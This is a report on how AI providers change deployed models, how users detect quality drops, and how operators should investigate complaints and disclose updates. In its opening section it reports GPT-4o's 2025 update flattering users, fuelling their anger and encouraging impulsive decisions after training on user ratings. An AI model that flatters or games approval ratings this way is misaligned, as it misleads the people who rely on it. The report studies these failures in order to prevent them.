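In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

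OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

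The likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on the same ratings, so a model trained to earn good ratings was likely to do well in those trials.

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it hadn't announced the update, and its release notes gave few details. Users noticed within days anyway. Flattery can show in any answer, so a user doesn't have to check facts to see it.

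### Faults in serving Claude

The three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 took longer to find. None of them involved a decision to change the model.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | First fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors | September 2 |
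| Compiler bug | August 25 | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | September 4 |

At first, misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too.

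A fault like this can be obvious to one user but nearly invisible in an average. Suppose, for example, that 10% of answers are normally bad, but 30% are bad on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of bad answers rises only to 10.16%. By the earlier formula for a perfect observer, someone checking a random sample of all answers would need about 220,000 to detect the fault, while a user whose whole conversation stayed on the wrong server would need about 19.

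Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's change to the servers.

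### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is the fullest account of a decline that users noticed. It traces weeks of complaints about the coding agent to three separate changes, all in the product around the model. Customers who used the API directly were unaffected.

The first change was a deliberate trade-off between quality and speed. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with its thinking effort set to high, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its tests gave slightly worse but much faster results on most tasks. A dialog box in the program explained the change.

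Users soon began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a selector to make the setting easier to see, but most people kept the medium default. On April 7, Anthropic changed the default back to high.

Not everyone saw the dialog. When Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, explained the change on the forum Hacker News, one programmer replied that he had learned of it only when output quality "nosedived". He estimated that he had lost a day of work because of it.

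The second change, which Anthropic released on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that at each step the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. The change was meant to save computation by deleting the old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, after one such break, the program deleted all but the latest piece of reasoning at every later step, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things.

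Users described forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Some also complained that they reached their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because each deletion forced its servers to process the conversation again.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trial use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

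The third change was a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic added it with the release of Opus 4.7 on April 16 because the model tended to write at length. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

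A single programmer could hardly have measured a drop of that size. If a tool's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a perfect observer needs about 1,100 checked tasks to detect it, but this instruction was in use for only four days.

The three changes overlapped only in part:

| Period | Lower default effort | Reasoning deleted after a break | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Yes | No | No |
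| March 26 to April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7 to 9 | No | Yes | No |
| April 10 to 15 | No | No | No |
| April 16 to 19 | No | No | Yes |

Programmers who had changed the effort setting to high and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until April 16, while those who kept the default and often left sessions idle would have had trouble for five weeks. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it found them hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the faults. Many staff were using a different build from the public one.

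Anthropic told users about the lower effort setting in the product, so it was not a silent update. Its account describes no such notice for the other two changes, the deletion bug and the brevity instruction. The bug was unintended, but Anthropic could have announced the instruction. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) asked for that.

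### What one user's logs could prove

InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

Cherny disputed the analysis's estimate that reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February. That month, Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning by default, and the stored session files no longer contained it, so the model could have been thinking as much as before while the logs recorded less. This objection doesn't apply to the tool calls, which show what the model did, though they come from one set of projects.

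If quality fell in February, none of Anthropic's three changes can explain it, because the earliest took effect in March. Cherny mentions another possible cause. From February 9, Claude Code let Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning. In a separate exchange, Cherny read five transcripts from a user who had complained. The effort setting was high throughout, but the model had done no reasoning in the steps where it invented details, such as a version number. Anthropic's published explanation may therefore be incomplete.

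Outsiders can't check the companies' accounts in any detail. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and that it deleted old reasoning to speed up resumed sessions. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the aim was to cut costs.

### When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o. Users protested so strongly, many under the hashtag #keep4o, that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Because users knew about the change, their reaction shows what they care about when a model changes, but not whether they would have noticed it on their own.

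Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums. They used language models to classify each post's attitude and topics, then compared posts from before and after each release. After GPT-5 was released, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release they studied. Many people mourned the loss of a familiar companion, but posts about declining performance and inconsistent behaviour also became more common, and users described writing and coding routines that no longer worked.

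*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found both kinds of complaint in about 1,500 posts on X. Users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building prompts and procedures around its answers, and the replacement made much of that effort useless. They were describing the same loss of a mental model that Bansal and colleagues illustrated with the example of a doctor.

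People who treat a chatbot as a partner or close friend may pay the closest attention to its tone. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41,867 posts and comments from a forum for such people, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found the company's changes, such as new models and safety limits, more disruptive than the opinions of friends, fellow forum members or the public. Some wrote instructions to bring back the old personality, and others moved their companion to another company's chatbot.

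Users can misdescribe a change even when they complain about tone. Many called GPT-4o's successors "cold" or "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims across generations of GPT models and found that empathy had not changed. The users may still have been reacting to a real change, such as a different writing style, that they had no better word for.

### Whether people notice accuracy

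None of these studies shows that people can detect a fall in accuracy. Rahimzadeh and colleagues counted posts that said performance had declined but did not test whether it had. In a comment collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one user wrote that the new version "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself", but that user already knew the model was new and may have been looking for faults.

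The coding incidents are better evidence, because programmers often find out quickly whether code works. Claude Code's users noticed a problem while Anthropic's tests still looked normal. They recognised it from symptoms such as repeated steps, without needing to estimate an error rate, much as a radiologist might become suspicious after seeing one large tumour missed.

In ordinary chatbot use, people can't tell that a date is wrong just by looking at it. None of the companies' accounts describes chatbot users noticing a modest fall in factual accuracy. A drop in quality can also go unnoticed when nobody is reading the answers. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that such a drop is obvious when a person works with Claude Code directly, but that in an automated process it can stay hidden until several tasks later.

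On this evidence, people notice changes in tone and personality, and errors that their work quickly exposes. There is little sign that they notice other errors.

### Complaints when nothing has changed

People also complain that a model has got worse when it hasn't changed. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, considered one of Anthropic's faults in August 2025 notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

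The strongest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a request and get answers from two models whose names are hidden until they vote. They can choose the better answer, call it a tie or vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

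Voters did not get worse at telling the models apart. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level. Rising standards could explain both results. Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 7 out of 10. A voter who accepts anything above 5 chooses the better one. If better models elsewhere raise her standard to 8, she rejects both, although she would still rank them in the same order.

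The rise also appeared among returning voters, whom the researchers identified by internet address, so a change in who voted doesn't fully explain it. Newcomers who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder requests don't seem to explain the rise either, since the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy requests in English. However, the researchers couldn't read the requests, and a host can run a fixed model with different settings. Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, where a change in settings is less likely, the rise was 1.16 points a month.

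A company that tracks user dissatisfaction could therefore see it rise steadily without having changed anything. Standards that rise by a point or two a month can't explain a surge in a single week, but publicity might. In November 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported a poll by the website Android Authority with more than 1,200 votes. Almost two thirds of those who used Google's Gemini said it had got worse in recent months. The poll is weak evidence of a fault, because readers chose whether to vote and the site had already written about people calling Gemini "dumber".

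Some cases fall between a real fault and a false alarm. Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased after OpenAI released a new model for it on September 15, 2025. OpenAI's usage figures showed no immediate sign of trouble. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that a team of engineers had investigated full-time and found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

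Users were also working differently. More of their sessions ran long enough that Codex replaced the conversation with a summary, which lowered accuracy each time, and they were connecting more outside tools. Some said tasks were taking longer, though response times had improved overall.

### How much a surge in complaints proves

Suppose a system has a real fault in 5% of weeks, and complaints surge in 80% of the weeks with a fault and 30% of the weeks without one. Only about 12% of the weeks with a surge would then have a real fault. The example uses invented figures because no company has published its own.

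| | Complaints surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a fault | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Weeks without a fault | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 325 | 675 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 325 surges come in a week with a fault. The operator would see about 17 surges a year, about two of them in weeks with a fault. Restoring the old version after every surge would be foolish, but so would ignoring surges, because a fault is about eight times as likely in a week with a surge (12.3%) as in a week without one (1.5%).

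The operator can learn more by looking at what the complaints have in common. Suppose complaints come mostly from one version or one group of servers in 60% of the surges caused by a real fault, but in only 5% of the others. Then 24 surges with a real fault and about 14 without one show this pattern, so a surge with the pattern has a 63% chance of coming from a real fault.

The operator can also allow for rising standards by comparing the updated version with one that hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used votes on other fixed models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average rise for each model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An operator that still serves an older snapshot could compare complaints about the two versions. If complaints rise equally for both, the update is probably not the cause.

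Published incidents can't show how often users miss a fault, because a company usually reports one after people have complained and it has found something. Suppose 20 faults occur, users notice five, and the company traces and explains three of those. Users will have noticed every fault in the public record but missed 15 of the 20. Researchers found the 37 suspected changes at hosted endpoints, described earlier, only because they were checking every hour. The known delays also cover only faults that somebody eventually found.

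### How to investigate complaints

An investigation should begin with cases that staff can reproduce, because an engineer can't test a complaint like "It got worse this week." A useful report includes the request, the answer, the time, the version and settings, and a session identifier. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, someone who complained was asked to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send its session number. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix its faults because users sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples.

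Staff can't always reproduce a bug in a new chat, so they also need the original session, with the user's permission. For example, the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only after an hour's break, so testing in a new chat would have missed it.

The next step is to group the complaints by version, model, server, hardware and kind of session, and to divide each count by the amount of traffic. Here is an invented example for a bug that affects only sessions resumed after a break:

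| Version | Kind of session | Sessions | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Continuous | 45,000 | 90 | 2.0 |
| Old | Resumed after a break | 5,000 | 10 | 2.0 |
| New | Continuous | 45,000 | 95 | 2.1 |
| New | Resumed after a break | 5,000 | 60 | 12.0 |

Total complaints are only about a quarter higher than the old rate would produce, which could be normal weekly variation, but in one group they are six times as common. OpenAI could make this kind of comparison for Codex after it changed the tool's feedback command to record which servers and hardware had handled each conversation. Engineers then sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

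Staff then replay the cases on the old and new versions, using exactly the same software as customers. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the public set-up. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a function on for some users and off for others, to leave fewer possible causes.

Each case needs several fresh runs on both versions, because complaints are a biased sample. Suppose both versions fail 20% of the time on any given request. Everyone who complained about the new version saw it fail. If staff replay those requests only on the old version, about 80% will succeed, and the old version will look far better than the new one even though they are equally reliable. If instead a request fails in 3 of 20 runs on the old version and 14 of 20 on the new one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

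When the new version really is worse, staff can look for the cause by reverting one change at a time. If people are being harmed, the operator should restore the whole old version before looking for the cause, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Some changes do damage only in combination, as Anthropic's brevity instruction did when it hurt coding quality together with other changes to the prompt. A thorough investigation tests each change both by adding it to the old version and by removing it from the new one. Adding changes separately would miss a fault that requires two of them, but removing either one would make the fault disappear. If two changes each cause the same symptom, removing one leaves the symptom in place, and staff will find the causes only by adding each change separately.

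Once a fix is out, complaints in the affected group should return to the usual rate, and developers can add the cases that revealed the fault to the regression tests for later updates.

If staff find nothing, they should record the complaints as unexplained and keep the cases. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user who publishes as johnzfitch, gives a timeline of a Codex bug that first reached users on October 1, 2025. The bug came from a security measure that ran before the program started. OpenAI's investigation ended that month without finding it. On January 8, 2026, the user sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce the bug and measurements of its effect. The timeline dates the fix to the next day.

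## Telling users what has changed

Users would have less to work out for themselves if operators told them about each change. But users who know only that the system was updated still can't tell which of its new answers to trust.

### Why news of an update isn't enough

In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital cases, an update fixed 70 cases and broke 50. Suppose a doctor remembers that the old version gave one diagnosis for a set of symptoms, and the new version gives another. The new version is better overall, but if one of the two diagnoses is right, the chance that it is the new one is only 70 in 120, or 58%.

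The patient's age makes a large difference. For patients over 65, the new software fixed 10 diagnoses and broke 40, so when the old and new diagnoses differ, the new one is right only 20% of the time. For younger patients, it is right 86% of the time (60 of 70). A doctor who knows only that the software has been updated can't work out any of these figures.

Hatherley calls the doctor's problem update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a system can't explain why, in general, its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Explaining the new version alone doesn't solve this. She may understand why it diagnosed heart failure and still not know why the old one diagnosed pneumonia from the same data. She may accept the new answer because she is tired, or because she assumes that newer means better, as some of Wang and Yin's participants did.

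One objection is that people change their minds too, and hospitals revise treatment guidelines without every doctor learning why. Hatherley replies that unexplained changes do harm in these cases too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, and advises far fewer patients than a widely used AI system. A chatbot can also explain why its answer has changed when asked, but it usually has no access to its predecessor's workings, so the explanation would be a guess.

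### Three remedies and their limits

Hatherley's first remedy is a bi-factual explanation, which compares two things that both happened. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point per £1,000 of income plus points for each year in their current job, and approves anyone with at least 50. An update then cuts the points per year from four to two. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in the job for six years would have scored 54 before the update (30 + 24) but scores 42 after it (30 + 12).

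An ordinary explanation would show the loan officer that this applicant needs another £8,000 of income. That is true but doesn't explain why she approved a similar person last month. A bi-factual explanation would show her that the new version gives less weight to time in a job, so she could predict which other applicants the update will affect.

The explanation is exact here because the model is simple. A neural network may have millions of weights, and explanation software can only approximate how it reaches a result. A comparison of two such approximations may sound convincing but be wrong. Hatherley therefore suggests that interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly, may often be the better choice where mistakes are serious. Critics object that these models are less accurate. He answers that researchers dispute how large this loss is, and that the important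 measure is how well the person and the model perform together.

Software can describe how two versions of a model differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview release, partly by having a language model describe the differences in plain words. It found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. A company whose software can't display tables would want to know about the first change. But the description doesn't show why the model changed or whether its answers are more accurate.

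The second remedy is a running report. After each update, the developer issues an update card with new test results, changes in the training data, and any new weaknesses or biases. A card that listed fixed and broken cases by age would have helped the doctor a great deal. It still wouldn't explain a particular diagnosis, and reading it takes time. Developers often neglect documentation, and frequent updates make it impractical to write a card for each one. Cursor's Tab model, with a new version every two hours or less, would need at least 12 cards a day.

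The third remedy is to make updates more compatible, so that there is less to explain. The hospital's update had a compatibility score of 94.4%. Raising it to 99% would cut broken cases from 50 to 9, but raising compatibility usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The hospital also has to know which of the old answers were right. That is difficult for sepsis, because doctors have no universally agreed definition or test for it.

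Even a perfectly compatible update can lead users to make mistakes. If a doctor has learned to overrule the model on a certain kind of case and the update fixes the model's errors on those cases, she will overrule correct answers until someone tells her about the change.

### From models to whole systems

Ferrario and Hatherley extend the idea from models to everything around them that can affect the outputs or what they mean. They treat update opacity as a failure to get useful information to the right person. Perhaps nobody recorded the change, or the record is in a document that users never see, or users see it but find it too technical to act on.

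Ferrario and Hatherley's main example is a program that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait. New software on the hospitals' scanners alters the images, so the provider retrains the model. The retrained model is slightly more accurate overall and needs no new approval, but it recommends transfer more often for some older patients. The doctors have minutes to decide and can't read a technical report, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a banner in the program: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Doctors could tap it for details.

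To decide which updates deserve a banner, the provider measures a set of properties at release and again after each update. It discloses the update if

Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

where m₀ holds the measurements at release, mᵢ holds those after update i, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the chosen threshold. The simplest distance is the sum of the differences. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 5 points:

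| Version | Overall accuracy | Transfers, under 75 | Transfers, over 75 | Distance from release | Distance from previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 90% | 20% | 30% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 91% | 20% | 32% | 3 | 3 |
| Update 2 | 91% | 21% | 34% | 6 | 3 |
| Update 3 | 90% | 20% | 30% | 0 | 6 |

Comparing each version with the original release catches gradual change, so the provider has to disclose update 2 even though each step was small. But under this rule the provider would not have to disclose update 3, which reverses what it has just told doctors to expect. The provider should therefore also compare each version with the last one it told users about. The choice of measurements matters too, because a provider that tracked only overall accuracy would never reach the threshold in this example. Ferrario and Hatherley leave these choices to be justified case by case.

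They also want staff to acknowledge each notice, so that a hospital can later establish who knew about a change. A click shows that someone received the notice, but not that they understood it. The record of that click could also help a provider shift blame for a mistake onto a busy doctor.

### Showing people the difference

An operator can show users the old and new versions at work instead of describing the change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) found, in a study with 280 online participants, that the choice of examples then matters a great deal. Each participant watched a simple AI agent move around a grid and corrected moves they disagreed with. The agent earned or lost points by collecting coloured balls and lost points for stepping in lava. The system then picked the agent that agreed best with the participant's corrections from a small ready-made set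 and offered it as an update.

This happened five times. Before each choice, the researchers reminded participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. One group then watched the old and new agents play the board on which the participants had just given feedback. Another group watched the board where the two agents' scores differed most, and a third watched a random board. These three groups could accept or reject the update. A fourth group was only told that the agent had changed and had to keep the new version.

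When an update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the familiar board were right only 42.0% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

The familiar board is misleading because the system chose the update to fit corrections people had made on that board. In the group that had to accept every update, 74% of updates improved play on the familiar board, but only 65% improved it on average. So at least 9% of updates improved play on that board but not on average. A chatbot company would create the same problem if a user complained about a bad answer and the company showed them only the corrected version of that answer.

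People rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55), though they were about equally satisfied with the two displays overall. A company that asked users which display they preferred could easily pick the one that hides harmful updates. The familiar board did help people judge how the agent would play on that board, and Solomon and colleagues suggest combining the two displays.

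In this toy setting, the researchers could find the most revealing board because they knew every agent's exact score on every board. A hospital would need cases with known outcomes. A single striking example can also make an update look worse than it is. If an update improves 99 cases and ruins one, showing only the ruined case will make it look terrible, so users need to know how common each kind of change is.

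Users may not work out what has changed just by exploring both versions on their own. For *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), Mohanty, Lim and Luther ran an online experiment with face-recognition models. They also followed ten users of a website for identifying people in American Civil War photographs, who could switch between the site's old and new models for two weeks. Across the two studies, users formed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

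### What providers disclose

Providers of large language models publish a good deal about new releases but much less about later changes. In the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change records and safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 (44.4%). OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8).

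| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public record of releases or changes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents snapshots that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags changes that affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
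| Names the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

OpenAI's 40-page safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the model customers use, because it named the released snapshot it had evaluated. Even so, an outsider couldn't confirm that the same snapshot was answering a request.

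Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed version with a content hash, a code computed from its files, so any change to them produces a different code. A customer who records the code can later check whether the version has changed.

Outside tests could fill some of the gaps, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read to do so. Only Cohere restricts it explicitly. The other five forbid certain competitive uses, and Abraham and Bucknall judge that a provider could apply this wording to benchmarking.

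One person assigned all the scores, although a co-author checked the evidence behind them. The scorecard covers only what outsiders can see, so a low score doesn't prove that a company keeps poor internal records. The study is also inconsistent about how many providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, giving four in one place and three in another.

### When a change should trigger disclosure

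Instead of leaving providers to decide which changes are "material", Abraham and Bucknall propose three specific triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
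| Component | Any change to the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, thinking budget or tokenizer | Log the change publicly by a deadline |

The component trigger would have covered Anthropic's brevity instruction for Claude Code. The other two triggers work only if the tests include the right questions. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o didn't measure flattery, so a capability trigger based on them could have missed it.

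Providers could also game the triggers by keeping answers to the fixed prompts stable while behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but concede that this would only reduce the problem. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith.

Too many notices can be as useless as none. A doctor who uses five systems with weekly updates would get 260 notices a year. If 5% of the updates affect her work, only 13 of those will be useful to her, and she will probably stop reading the notices. A public log can hold every component change, while users get a message only about changes that should alter what they do.

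Users seem to want some information. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports a survey of 109 people in which 89% wanted at least some transparency about system prompts, and about 55% wanted it when a system is updated. Information overload was among their main reservations. In addition, 73% accepted security risks as a valid argument for secrecy, and 57% accepted the risk of misuse.

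A provider may have good reasons to keep the exact wording of a prompt or filter private, since it could help people get around a safety rule or let competitors copy the work. But the provider can still describe the effect of a change, for example by warning that the system will now refuse more questions about medication doses. If even that would help attackers, the provider can tell auditors first and the public later.

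Users can't tell from an AI system's published instructions how its answers will change. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted an instruction that Grok should not shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. Three days later it added a similar one. Neumann and colleagues could trace both edits in xAI's public files, but the files don't show how much Grok's answers changed.

### Keeping the old version

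Users who could keep the old version would have time to compare it with the new one. The provider currently decides how long they have. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Safety or legal problems can shorten these periods. The GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after OpenAI announced the shutdown.

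People who use the chatbot can get much less notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had brought the model back the previous August, partly because some paying users needed more time, so those users had already had months to try its successors. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI gave business and education customers until 3 April to move the custom chatbots they had built on GPT-4o. Organisations can also turn on some older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Business, Enterprise, and Edu users*.

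Two weeks is short for a user who starts comparing the two versions only when the notice arrives. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% takes about 157 checked answers from each version, or 16 days at ten a day from each. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 540 from each, or nearly eight weeks at the same rate.

These figures make a stronger case for a right to a transition period than for a right to keep a version forever. Old versions cost money to run, may contain dangerous faults, and become less accurate as the world changes. Chishti and Oyinloye point out that a customer's own version control can also fail if the provider changes a hosted model without changing its endpoint.

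### A model change notice

For example, the operator of the message-sorting system for six clinics has retrained it on messages from a new patient app. On the 3,000 stored urgent messages, the old version missed 15 and the new one misses 11, because it fixes seven errors and adds three. The update meets every limit in the clinics' requirement, but the nurses still need to know about it. The invented notice below is for them.

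| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What is changing | A new version starts on 1 March. We trained it on messages from the new patient app. |
| What you will notice | It will mark about 290 messages a week as urgent across the six clinics, up from 260. |
| Where it is better | In our tests it caught 7 urgent messages that the old version missed, mostly short ones from the app. |
| Where it is worse | It missed 3 urgent messages that the old version caught. All came from patients over 75 who described a fall without using the word. |
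| What to do | Until 29 March, read messages from patients over 75 first each day. |
| What stays the same | It still marks every message on our fixed list about chest pain, trouble breathing and suicidal thoughts. It can't delete or answer messages. |
| What we don't know | We tested only 300 urgent messages from patients over 75, so the 3 new misses may be chance. |
| The old version | Until 29 March, you will also see its marks on messages from patients over 75. Please report any urgent message that only one version marks. |

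Notices about model updates can be quite general. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI says a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant makes answers easier to read, more natural and less often overlong. That prepares users for a new style, but an accountant can't tell from it whether the model has become worse at reading invoices. OpenAI can't test every customer's task, and Mohanty and colleagues note that thorough testing becomes impractical as systems enter fields their developers didn't anticipate. A business that builds on a hosted model should therefore test the update on its own cases and write its own notice for staff.

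Clinic managers need to know about the extra 30 calls a week so they can plan staffing. Auditors and the person responsible for safety need the full record, including the exact versions, the results for each group, who approved the change and how to undo it. Patients don't need a notice about every update, but the clinics should tell them if they need to do something differently, such as phone about a fall instead of sending a message.

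The operator should send the notice about two weeks before a planned update. Nurses may miss a single notice, as one Claude Code user did, so the operator should also keep a short reminder beside the message list for the first month. The reminder could give the totals and link to the three missed messages and a few of the seven newly caught ones, so that nurses see both kinds of change. Ferrario and Hatherley call for tests of how different notices affect people's use of a system. The clinics can run a simple test by checking whether nurses do read older patients' messages first.

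Sometimes an operator discovers a fault late and can warn users only afterwards. The notice should include the dates and the kinds of answers affected, so that users can recheck earlier work. For the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, the notice would cover sessions that people resumed between 26 March and 10 April 2026 after a long break.

Offering the old version makes sense when it does better on a group of cases that users can recognise and mistakes are serious. If the clinics had used both versions' marks on messages from patients over 75, they would have missed 8 of the 3,000 stored messages instead of 11, but there would have been some extra calls. The operator should not offer the old version if it has a dangerous fault or can't handle current data. If the new version is still missing older patients' falls on 29 March, the operator should keep the old marks until it has fixed the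 problem.
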